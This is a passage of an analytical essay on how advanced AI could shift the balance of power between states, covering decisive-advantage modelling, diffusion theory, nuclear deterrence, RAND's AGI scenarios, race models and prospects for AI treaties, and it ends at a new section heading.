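Hendrycks and Mazarr disagree about how much the first country to reach superintelligence would gain, which is largely why Hendrycks would threaten a rival's data centres while Mazarr would make America's harder to disrupt. If the gain is small or soon fades, a country can tolerate coming second and has no good reason to go to war to prevent it. If the gain keeps growing, one side could end up in charge.

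Forecasts differ on how AI will change the number of major powers. Some people expect a return to one dominant power, because the first country to automate AI research would pull ahead of all the others. Others expect the United States and China to remain the two leading powers, because only they could afford enough chips and neither could outpace the other. Power could also spread more widely, since models are easy to copy and matching an old one costs less every year.

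### From a lead of months to a decisive advantage

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he described it as sufficient for "complete world domination". A lead of a few months in today's models is far too small for that, but it could grow if AI took over the work of improving AI.

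*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND modelling study (Sytsma, 2026), uses Eth and Davidson's estimates of how fast AI software might improve. Better software currently has the same effect as doubling a developer's computing power about every six months. If AI systems did the research, progress might be three to six times as fast, which would cut the doubling time to one or two months.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China when its AI systems take over AI research, and its software gets twice as much out of each chip. China needs another six months to reach the same point. If American progress is four times as fast during those months, American software doubles in efficiency four times, which would have taken two years at the old pace. China then automates its own research and improves just as quickly. It is still six months behind, but American software now gets 16 times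 as much out of each chip as China's does.

The table repeats this calculation for other leads and speeds. Each figure shows how many times more the leader's software gets out of a chip than a rival's.

| Lead when AI takes over the research | At that moment | Once the rival catches up to that point, if research is 3 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 6 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
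| 6 months | 2 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 12 months | 4 | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |

The calculation assumes a single jump in speed. If each improvement also sped up the next, the gap would keep widening after China had automated its research. If the research ran short of chips for experiments, or of easy improvements, the gap would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that China learns nothing from American work, which is unlikely. Sytsma assumes that three-quarters of the speed-up passes to the rival, but the leader can still pull further ahead.

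A country with better software must then turn it into wealth or weapons before its rival catches up or attacks. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects this to take time. An AI system might produce a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, arrange production and train an army to use it. This involves thousands of decisions on which people and organisations want different things. Fearon also thinks some problems will be impossible for any computer, such as predicting a general's line of attack when the general picks it by tossing a coin in private.

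Robots and automated factories could remove some of these delays, so Fearon's point is strongest in the first years after a breakthrough, when a lead of months would also matter most.

### Dominance without an intelligence explosion

Sytsma also considers ways a country could pull away from its rivals without self-improving AI. One is a "hardware moat", in which a country spends its AI earnings on data centres, runs more AI in them and earns more. Another is a "flywheel", in which wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve the models, and better models lead to wider use. Either could work even if the leader's best ideas leaked to its rival.

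Sytsma simulated a leader and a follower under thousands of combinations of assumptions to see how often such leads last. A short account of the results, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, defines a lead as decisive when the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's and the gap is still growing. By comparison, American GDP per head today is only about 30 times India's.

Between 40 and 60 percent of the simulations reached the threshold, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded. Almost all of these involved AI that sped up its own progress, and they typically took about 10 years, though a few took three. Only 82 of 4,000 reached the threshold without such AI, nearly all through the hardware moat, and they typically took 14.5 years.

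The percentages are weak evidence of how likely dominance is. Sytsma had to choose a range for how fast a technological lead compounds, from shrinking 30 percent a year to growing 50 percent, and drew values evenly from it. The lead grows in more than three-fifths of that range. A range less favorable to the leader would have produced far fewer cases of dominance, and nobody has the data to determine which range is right.

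The comparison between routes is more useful. Sytsma tested what happened when the follower tried to slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of hardware. Even if the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, this prevented more than 90 percent of the decisive outcomes that came from accumulating hardware, but only 12 percent of those that came from an intelligence explosion. China's restrictions on rare-earth exports in 2025 show that a follower can have this kind of leverage, at least while the leader depends on it for materials.

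The model has only two blocs, with no allies or neutral countries, and it leaves out war and loss of control. It also assumes AI can completely replace human workers in producing goods and services. It therefore describes how far two economies could diverge if nothing else disrupted them.

### How a lead leaks away

Technological leads have usually faded. Britain once dominated machinery, but other countries learned to compete despite its efforts to keep its methods at home. They also learned to compete in semiconductors, which the United States once dominated. AI can spread much faster than a steam engine, because a trained model is a file that can be copied.

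Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model the day it comes out. A spy who steals a closed model gives one government the same ability. Imitation takes longer, but DeepSeek needed only four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Costs also fall as algorithms improve.

These channels spread existing abilities better than they help others catch up with the leaders. A government that steals a model gets today's version but not the team building the next one, and it may lack the chips to run millions of copies. According to the summary of Sytsma's study, DeepSeek's efficiency brought it close to the best American models but did nothing by itself to close the gaps in data centres or in the use of AI across the economy.

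Falling costs can spread AI more widely while also widening the gap between leaders and latecomers. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train today, and the cost of matching it falls tenfold a year, a rate within the range Barnett cites. In three years a latecomer could match it for $1 million. But at the growth rates Woodward and Rogoyski report, that year's leading model would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion.

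Whether this counts as a spread of power depends on what the model is used for. In a war, relative strength matters, so an army with a three-year-old model may lose to one with the latest. But a model that can design a pathogen remains just as dangerous when a better one appears. Fearon expects AI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups who gain access to biological and chemical weapons, or who use AI to destroy public trust. One or two states could therefore control the best AI and still become less able to protect their own people.

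### Ding's diffusion theory

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, even if it didn't invent the technology or build the best version. He thinks the debate pays too much attention to who invents things.

Ding mainly argues against the "leading-sector" theory, under which a country rises by dominating the most important new industries and collecting near-monopoly profits. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Ding's own theory and the leading-sector theory emphasise different things in each industrial revolution.

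| Period | What the leading-sector theory emphasises | What Ding emphasises | Economic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Textiles and steam engines | British trade associations supported a large class of engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machinery spread across industries | Britain rose |
| Second industrial revolution | Electricity and chemicals, where German scientists excelled | The United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries | The United States overtook Britain |
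| Third industrial revolution | Consumer electronics, which Japanese firms dominated | Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy | The United States stayed ahead of Japan |

Japan is the most revealing case because the leading-sector theory predicts a change in the leading power that never happened. But David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan, unlike China, was never likely to catch up with the United States. Japan had about half as many people, so it would have needed about twice the output per person to overtake the American economy. If Kang is right, Japan's failure needs no special explanation and gives Ding's theory less support.

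Ding attributes differences in diffusion mainly to skills. A country needs some brilliant researchers, but it needs many more ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to a factory, a bank or a hospital. He measures the breadth of technical education instead of counting prizes or patents, and he uses data from many countries to study how training in software engineering relates to the spread of computers. By this standard, China's lead in science and technology doctorates is less informative than it seems, because most companies that adopt AI won't need a researcher with a doctorate.

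Applying the theory to AI, Ding concludes that the United States is better placed to build the skills it needs. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but it lags in software engineering and in its businesses' use of digital technology. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Ding, says in its introduction that China is much worse at spreading technology than mainstream accounts suggest. China's AI+ Initiative suggests that its government has noticed the problem, but a plan can't quickly supply the engineers China needs.

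If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in the best models matters little. General-purpose technologies have taken decades to raise productivity, so power would shift slowly and a rival would have time to respond. This supports Scharre's view that adoption matters more than invention, and it makes a sudden return to one dominant power unlikely.

Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, finds the theory persuasive about the past but hard to use. Analysts may recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has spread, and a government facing an election has little reason to act on a change that takes 30 years. He also complains that the theory leaves out politics. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make the related point that governments sometimes deliberately block a technology from spreading, as the Trump administration has tried to do with renewable energy.

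Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and can reproduce itself, which is the hardest question for Ding's theory. If AI systems can do the work of the engineers who install AI, a country short of engineers could run more copies instead. Chips and electricity would then be the scarce resources, and the history of machine tools would be a poor guide. His theory is more convincing for AI that still needs people to fit it into their work than for AGI as Sytsma models it, which doesn't need people for this.

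### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a lead

Even a country with far better AI and a much larger economy might be unable to dominate a nuclear power. Fearon points out that before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, whereas a nuclear state can destroy the cities without defeating the army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States can't safely invade it. Despite its wealth, the United States also hasn't persuaded North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, to give up his nuclear programme.

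Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake. By this reasoning, even the 100-fold income gap in Sytsma's simulations would not let the richer country conquer the poorer one.

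A country could escape this logic only with a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could provide such a first strike. Fearon thinks AI, even superintelligence, is unlikely to provide either.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Suppose a country has 200 weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only 13 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, at least one weapon still survives 18 percent of the time, and one can destroy a city. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since the same software fault could ruin many attacks at once. Fearon stresses that the attacker could never rehearse the operation,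 so no leader could know whether the true figure was 99.9 percent or much lower.

The defender can also make the task harder. Decoys multiply the targets. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining data from so many sensors could exceed what any computer can do. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. A cyberattack on a rival's command systems would disable its weapons only temporarily, and armed forces can isolate those systems more strictly from outside networks.

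Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to build. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country can add decoys or build more missiles. Even if a defence stopped every attack from the air, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already done something similar with conventional weapons, smuggling drones deep into Russia and using them to attack airfields.

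Fearon admits that an AI system able to control the minds of enemy leaders would defeat his argument. He replies that we can't usefully discuss policy if we may imagine any ability at all. That is fair, but it leaves open how much a real system could do through blackmail or deception. His case also assumes that the defender has time to respond. Submarines for Lake Baikal would take years to build, whereas Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would come from a sudden leap. China's existing weapons would still be hard to destroy after such a leap, but its margin of safety would be smaller.

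The argument also applies only to states that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. AI could help a country take territory from states that have neither, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But overall he expects AI to favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. Still, a country whose lead in AI let it dominate every country without nuclear weapons would hold a great deal of power, and other governments would have a strong reason to build nuclear weapons too.

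Fear of a first strike could be dangerous even if no such strike would work. Brundage warns that a government may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Beliefs also influenced participants in exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), who imagined how the US government should respond to news of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

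Fearon considers a planned attack unlikely, because few leaders would see enough benefit to justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy, but concedes that this could start an arms race with its own dangers. Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it was worried about American missile defences, even though those defences were far from perfect.

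### RAND's eight futures

Most of these arguments compare two countries, but the outcome also depends on how many actors can build AGI. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) sketch eight futures, sorted by whether several actors develop AGI or one leads, and by who gains. They tested and revised these futures after interviewing 26 people, including AI researchers and former policymakers.

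| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the chips | **The New '90s:** the United States controls the best AGI and decides who may use it |
| Its adversaries | **Cold War 2:** China draws level and the two compete for influence | **Authoritarian Advantage:** China uses AGI more widely and exports its systems |
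| Neither | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and small states all have it | **The AGI Coup:** both the United States and its adversaries lose power |
| AGI development halts | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers evade | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** war stops development |

A single leader makes the gains larger and the failures worse. In the coalition future, the United States shares its advantage with allies and depends on them to keep chips from its rivals, so a quarrel among allies could end the arrangement. In the New '90s, everyone else is more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it. The United States can then act alone, but the outcome depends on whether its government uses its control well.

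Pavel and colleagues trace part of the difference to the balance between attack and defence. In the coalition future, defence keeps up with attack, so governments can let AGI spread and ordinary organisations can use it to protect themselves. In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, and the US government takes direct control. An advantage for attack, which is Jervis's condition for a severe security dilemma, would therefore also push governments to concentrate AI in fewer hands.

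Cost separates Cold War 2 from the Wild Frontier, two other futures in which several actors develop AGI. If AGI stays expensive, only the United States and China can keep up, and they remain the two leading powers, as in Cold War 2. If it becomes cheap, or if someone publishes or steals the most powerful models, power spreads well beyond states, as in the Wild Frontier. In Authoritarian Advantage, China becomes dominant by using AGI throughout society and not just by building it, which is close to Ding's theory.

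Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for the size of their effects and attach no probabilities to them. Their categories also do not easily fit a future in which two powers stay ahead together. They list Cold War 2 among the futures that favour America's adversaries, although it describes rough equality. They considered a separate outcome in which both powers gain over everyone else, but folded it into the others because they expected one side to gain more. For France or India, whether both powers pull ahead could matter as much as which of them comes first.

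### Chips, models and codes

The United States and China hold most of today's AI computing power, and the United States has far more than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its sample of large AI systems in early 2025, and China about 15 percent. The sample covered only part of the world's capacity and may have missed secret Chinese systems. But the two countries' combined share of about 90 percent matches other accounts, and it leaves about a tenth for everyone else.

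The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than a five-to-one ratio in chips suggests. Hassabis and Sheehan estimate it at six to 18 months, and the best open-weight models now come from China. Either extra chips add little to the quality of the best model, or imitation makes up for much of the shortage. Chips matter more once a model exists, because they limit how many copies a country can run. If those copies started doing AI research, five times as many chips could mean five times as many automated researchers, and a small gap between models could grow quickly.

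Most American chips belong to companies that compete with one another, so the American share is less concentrated than it looks. For example, one American company's model could find a weakness in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and a competitor could find the same weakness at about the same time.

Neither company could keep the advantage for long, so no single laboratory would have left the others behind. But if both told the US government first, it would know about a weakness in systems that other countries use and could decide whom to warn.

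That advantage might not last either. If finding the weakness mainly required a good enough model, Chinese laboratories would find it once their models caught up. Any organisation that had not switched to safer methods by then would be exposed.

Such a weakness would also affect Fearon's suggestion that nuclear commanders could protect their radio messages by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. If AI found flaws in the encryption, commanders would have to rely on the tables. These don't depend on a mathematical problem that a better model might solve, though a spy could still copy them.

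## Whether more powers make agreement harder

If AI spreads power among more countries, more governments will have to agree before restraint can work, which mostly hurts the chances of a treaty. But political scientists have debated since the 1960s whether a world of many powers is more dangerous than a world of two, and some of the arguments for many powers also apply to AI.

### Two powers, several or one

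Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. The United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, so neither had much to gain from starting a war. They were also strong enough to restrain their allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. With more powers, Waltz thought, governments have to watch several rivals at once and will sooner or later misjudge one of them. Waltz (2000) still held that competition among many powers is more complicated, because governments are less certain how strong the others are.

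Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected the opposite, that wars would become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. Both sides relied on the same arithmetic. *n* powers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each power must divide its attention among *n* − 1 others.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention each can give each rival, if divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
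| 8 | 28 | 14% |

Five powers form ten pairs, and Deutsch and Singer thought that in each pair, enemies on one issue might be allies on another. They also thought that an arms race takes a lot of attention, so a state with four rivals is less likely to respond to every arms purchase by any one of them. Waltz thought that ten relationships gave governments more chances to make mistakes, and that divided attention caused those mistakes. Deutsch and Singer still expected systems of many powers to destroy themselves in the long run, but more slowly than a tense system of two.

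After the Soviet collapse, Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that a world with one dominant power is both durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no other state could expect to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so none was likely to try, and that the United States could keep smaller rivalries under control. For AI, this would mean that a country without competitors could slow its development without anyone's agreement.

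Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, accepts that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but points out that this one power can still fight weaker states. The United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after 1989. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of its history but more than a quarter of its time at war. Similarly, having a single AI power might end the race but still leave weaker states with much to fear.

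Part of this dispute is about what "stable" means. Deutsch and Singer called a system stable only if no state became dominant, so the unipolar world Wohlforth describes can't be stable by their definition. Waltz first defined stability as both peace and durability, then dropped peace and called his earlier definition a mistake.

Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, used data on wars from 1815 to 1965 to show that both sides could be partly right. "Bipolar" can mean that two states hold most of the power or that states are divided into two hostile camps, and he separated these meanings. Europe had two camps but several great powers in the Second World War, and two superpowers but looser camps by the early 1970s. In the twentieth century, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, as Waltz would expect, and there was more war when states divided into two camps, as Deutsch and Singer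 would expect. Only the finding about concentrated power held in the nineteenth century.

Wayman's explanation is that a superpower can abandon a reckless ally because it doesn't really need allies. In 1914, Germany felt surrounded and had only one European ally, Austria-Hungary, so it promised almost unconditional support, and Austria-Hungary drew it into a war.

All this evidence comes from a handful of large wars. Hopf, in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, objects that Waltz relied on only three periods, the Cold War and the years before each world war, and did not consider what else might explain the differences between them. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible explanation. But if Wayman is right, the safest arrangement for AI would be two clear leaders and many countries aligned with neither. The most dangerous would be several AI powers of similar strength, divided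 into two blocs.

### How each extra rival strains trust

A treaty to restrain AI is harder to keep than an ordinary peace, because a single cheater may be enough to ruin it. In the version of the trust game where being left behind is a disaster, a government should hold back only if it is at least five-sixths (about 83 percent) sure that its rival will too. A government that is 90 percent sure of each rival therefore holds back if it has only one. With two rivals, the chance that both hold back is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so it races. With four, the chance that all of them hold back is 66 percent, and the government would have to be about 96 percent sure of each one to hold back.

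This treats the rivals' decisions as independent and every rival as equally dangerous. But a government that sees others holding back may be more willing to join them, and four countries can punish a cheater more severely than one can. A country without enough chips to train a leading model also can't win by cheating. The treaty's prospects therefore depend on how many states could win a race, which at present is probably two.

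### Adding teams to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of competitors affects safety. The competitors in the model are development teams, but people often apply the argument to states.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects the score much more than safety does, so cutting safety does little to help a team win.

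Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. The effects of one team cutting its safety by a tiny amount *d* are:

- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it *dse*/*µ*.
- It also adds *d* to the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which costs it *d*/*n*.

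Teams keep cutting safety until the expected gain from cutting further equals the expected loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *e* and *µ* both at 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they worry less about the disaster their own carelessness could cause if they won.

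Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. This table applies their formulas with *e* at 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *µ* = 1 | 5 teams, *µ* = 1 | 2 teams, *µ* = 2 | 5 teams, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but it can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, which is almost none if the top two teams are nearly equal.

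Lower enmity reduces the risk. If *e* falls to 0.5 while *µ* stays at 1, two teams that don't know any team's capability take full precautions, and the risk with five such teams falls from 80 to 60 percent. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

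People may react to weakness in the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and being behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. All but the leaders of a race are behind, so a race with more competitors gives more of them a reason to take risks.

The result about knowledge is a problem for Kreps's hope that governments would be safer if they could follow each other's progress. It is less of a problem for treaty inspections, which check whether a rival is keeping a promise, because the teams in this model can't make promises. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

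The model fits states poorly in other ways. It draws every team's capability from the same range, whereas real states have very unequal amounts of computing power. Adding a competitor with no chance of winning would barely change a real race. Like Roussel and colleagues' model, the model also leaves out the danger that the loser could later cause a disaster with its own AI. Finally, it assumes the same enmity between all teams, although an *e* near 1 may describe how some American officials feel about China but not how they feel about Japan.

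Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that the number of competitors has a similar effect among AI companies. In the main scenario, three companies race from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, but would take 69 under a rule that bound all three. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and about 4 percent under the rule. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is more informative than the exact figures.

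Adding companies raises the total risk in the cases Gan calculates. If the number of companies doesn't change how dangerous the whole industry is at a given pace, each extra company also makes the others race harder, because each company's speed then contributes less to the danger and the company gains less safety by slowing down.

Gan also finds that openness could slow the race. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, but receiving its rival's discoveries removes that reason, so this finding is compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues. Gan concedes that real companies publish late and keep some research private. Governments would surely keep more of their research private.

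### While two countries hold most of the chips

A small agreement is possible because AI is concentrated in two countries. As Barnett points out, the United States and China lead both in AI and in world politics, so they could make a deal and each bring in its allies. Diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to handle a few states that refused.

Barnett thinks this opportunity could be lost if AI development spreads, because more governments would then want something in return for their agreement. It could also be lost if more countries distance themselves from both the United States and China, which could then no longer count on persuading others to join. A war between the two would also end any hope of a deal and give both more reason to develop stronger AI.

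Other countries could undermine a treaty without catching up with the leaders. As algorithms improve, a country outside the treaty would need fewer chips to train a model the treaty bans. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse inspections. Barnett thinks that once chips have spread widely, governments may never be able to collect them.

He therefore wants to keep chips in a few large data centres that governments can track. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power instead of owning chips, and chipmaking equipment would go only to countries likely to accept inspections. But sovereign AI programmes are partly meant to avoid such dependence, and after the Anthropic cut-off it would be hard to convince governments that renting is safe. Each new national data centre may make its owner more secure but also make a later treaty more difficult. A binding American promise not to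 cut off allies might help such a treaty as much as better inspections would.

Chatham House expects AI to become more multipolar, partly because high military spending is building up AI industries in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. A fall in the value of the big AI companies could have the same effect. Large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, and if investors lost faith in that spending, attention could turn to cheaper open-source models that are good enough for most purposes. But Chatham House expects smaller countries to do better at spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for it than at building the best models. If that is right, the world could have many successful AI industries and still only two states whose agreement was essential.

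### Three nuclear powers

Nuclear arms control shows what can happen when a third power becomes too large to ignore. For half a century, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could limit their largest weapons without anyone else because no other arsenal came close in size. The last of these treaties, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but Donald Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and he has long wanted China to take part. China refused, as it had before, because its arsenal of roughly 600 warheads is far smaller than the other two.

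Equal limits are simple for two countries but can be impossible for three. Suppose the United States insists on having as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on having as many as the United States. If Russia has 1,550 deployed warheads and China has 600, the United States wants 2,150. Russia then builds up to 2,150, and the United States wants 2,750. Each round adds 600, and the two demands are compatible only if China has no warheads.

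A government doesn't need to make that demand. A country needs enough weapons to retaliate after an attack, and a second enemy doesn't necessarily double that number. Five powers even accepted unequal fleets in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But some country has to accept the smaller force, and China has shown no wish to make its present inferiority permanent.

The same problem would arise with AI, even between two countries. A limit on the size of training runs that applied equally to the United States and China would keep the United States ahead in chips and experience. China might accept that if it feared losing control of AI more than it feared staying behind. India or France would have a similar complaint about a deal between the two leading countries.

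Distrust may be a smaller obstacle than inequality. Barnett cites the START treaties, in which the Americans and Soviets accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. Both sides gave up roughly the same amount, which made the monitoring easier to accept.

### The case for more countries at the table

Chinese officials reject the idea that fewer parties are better. Their government calls for an "equal and orderly multipolar world" with the United Nations at its centre, and wants the same for AI. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping argued that no single dominant country should own AI. DWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?* reports that he called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than a "solo performance", and criticised governments that restrict Chinese technology in the name of national security.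 China also promised thousands of AI training opportunities for developing countries and launched an AI organisation in Shanghai with 29 countries.

Whatever China's motives, there is a good argument for including more countries. A country that had no part in writing the rules has little reason to enforce them. Since anyone can copy an open-weight model, two governments can't police AI alone for long. A treaty that shared the benefits with other countries would give them a reason to report smuggled chips instead of buying them.

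China's position also suits its interests. The United States is ahead in AI, and a broad forum would give China many potential allies against American restrictions. On nuclear weapons, where its arsenal lags even further behind, China prefers to stay out of talks. The United States is no more consistent, since it wants China in nuclear talks but has rejected global governance of AI.

Some writers think smaller countries are already building a system of AI governance without waiting for the leading powers. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The researchers expected rivalry to have split these bodies into camps, but found them converging on similar aims, such as accountability, data protection and help for workers.

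ASEAN and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, both want to keep AI decisions open to challenge, but by different methods. ASEAN wants people told when AI affects a decision about them, while APEC wants officials to approve such uses beforehand. Turbov thinks countries should accept each other's methods if they give people equivalent protection, so they could cooperate without identical laws.

This is encouraging about ordinary AI policy, but it is weak evidence about a race between great powers, because protecting data doesn't require anyone to give up a military advantage. Agreement is easiest to find where it requires the least sacrifice, and documents from international bodies probably overstate agreement because their members have to approve the wording.

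Turbov's stronger point is that a group with little AI of its own, such as ASEAN, can still have influence. ASEAN discusses technical standards with the United States, China's governance proposals with China, and training and infrastructure with India, without aligning itself with any of them. A country or group that hosts the talks can help set their agenda. Wayman writes that in a crisis such intermediaries can offer a neutral place to meet, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968, or propose terms that neither side could accept from its enemy. For AI, a middle power trusted by both sides might also host the inspectors.

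Middle powers could instead form a bloc, for example by pooling their computing power, as Lagodinsky proposed. This would simplify negotiations, because the United States, China and five separate middle powers make 21 pairs, while the two leaders and one bloc make three. But if the bloc used its chips to train a leading model, it would become a third competitor, which makes disaster more likely in the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model. A bloc would help an agreement more by bargaining over access and safety than by trying to catch up.

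### Wars among smaller states

Smaller countries can also draw the leading powers into conflict. Kempkey and colleagues note that 61 conflicts involving states were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. Six outside states are involved in Sudan's civil war, and Russian and American naval forces operate close to each other there.

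Kempkey and colleagues calculate the risk by multiplying the number of such conflicts by three probabilities: that great powers join on opposing sides, that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and that nobody defuses the crisis. In an example with invented numbers, there are 60 conflicts, a tenth of them draw in opposing great powers, and a tenth of those bring the powers close to fighting each other. If governments defuse 95 percent of these crises, the chance of a great-power war is about 3 percent. If they defuse only 90 percent, the chance doubles to about 6 percent.

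Kempkey and colleagues worry most that AI could make crises harder to defuse. No proxy war during the Cold War turned into a direct war between the superpowers, which they credit to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other directly, and could keep some distance from what their proxies did. Automated weapons leave less time, and faked videos make it harder to know what has happened. AI could also help governments manage crises. Kempkey and colleagues claim to know only the likely direction of these effects, not their size, and did not estimate the risk of great-power war from other causes for comparison.

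The chip industry adds a danger, because a superpower that depends on an ally may be drawn into a war to defend it. Wayman thought superpowers could restrain or abandon an ally because they didn't depend on it. Athens, by contrast, felt it had to defend Corcyra, a friendly city, to keep its large navy out of enemy hands, and that dispute helped to start the Peloponnesian War. Taiwan's chip factories give the United States a similar reason to intervene, even though it is much stronger than Athens was.

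## What past arms races and treaties show

People who want an AI race and people who want to prevent one both draw on the history of past rivalries, most often the nuclear one. The commission that advises Congress on China named its proposed AGI programme after the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and his co-authors modelled their threat of sabotage on mutual assured destruction. The heads of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that AI might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Niall Ferguson wants a new détente based on AI arms control. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) cites past arms control agreements as models for a treaty that would halt the technology.

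### The German bomb

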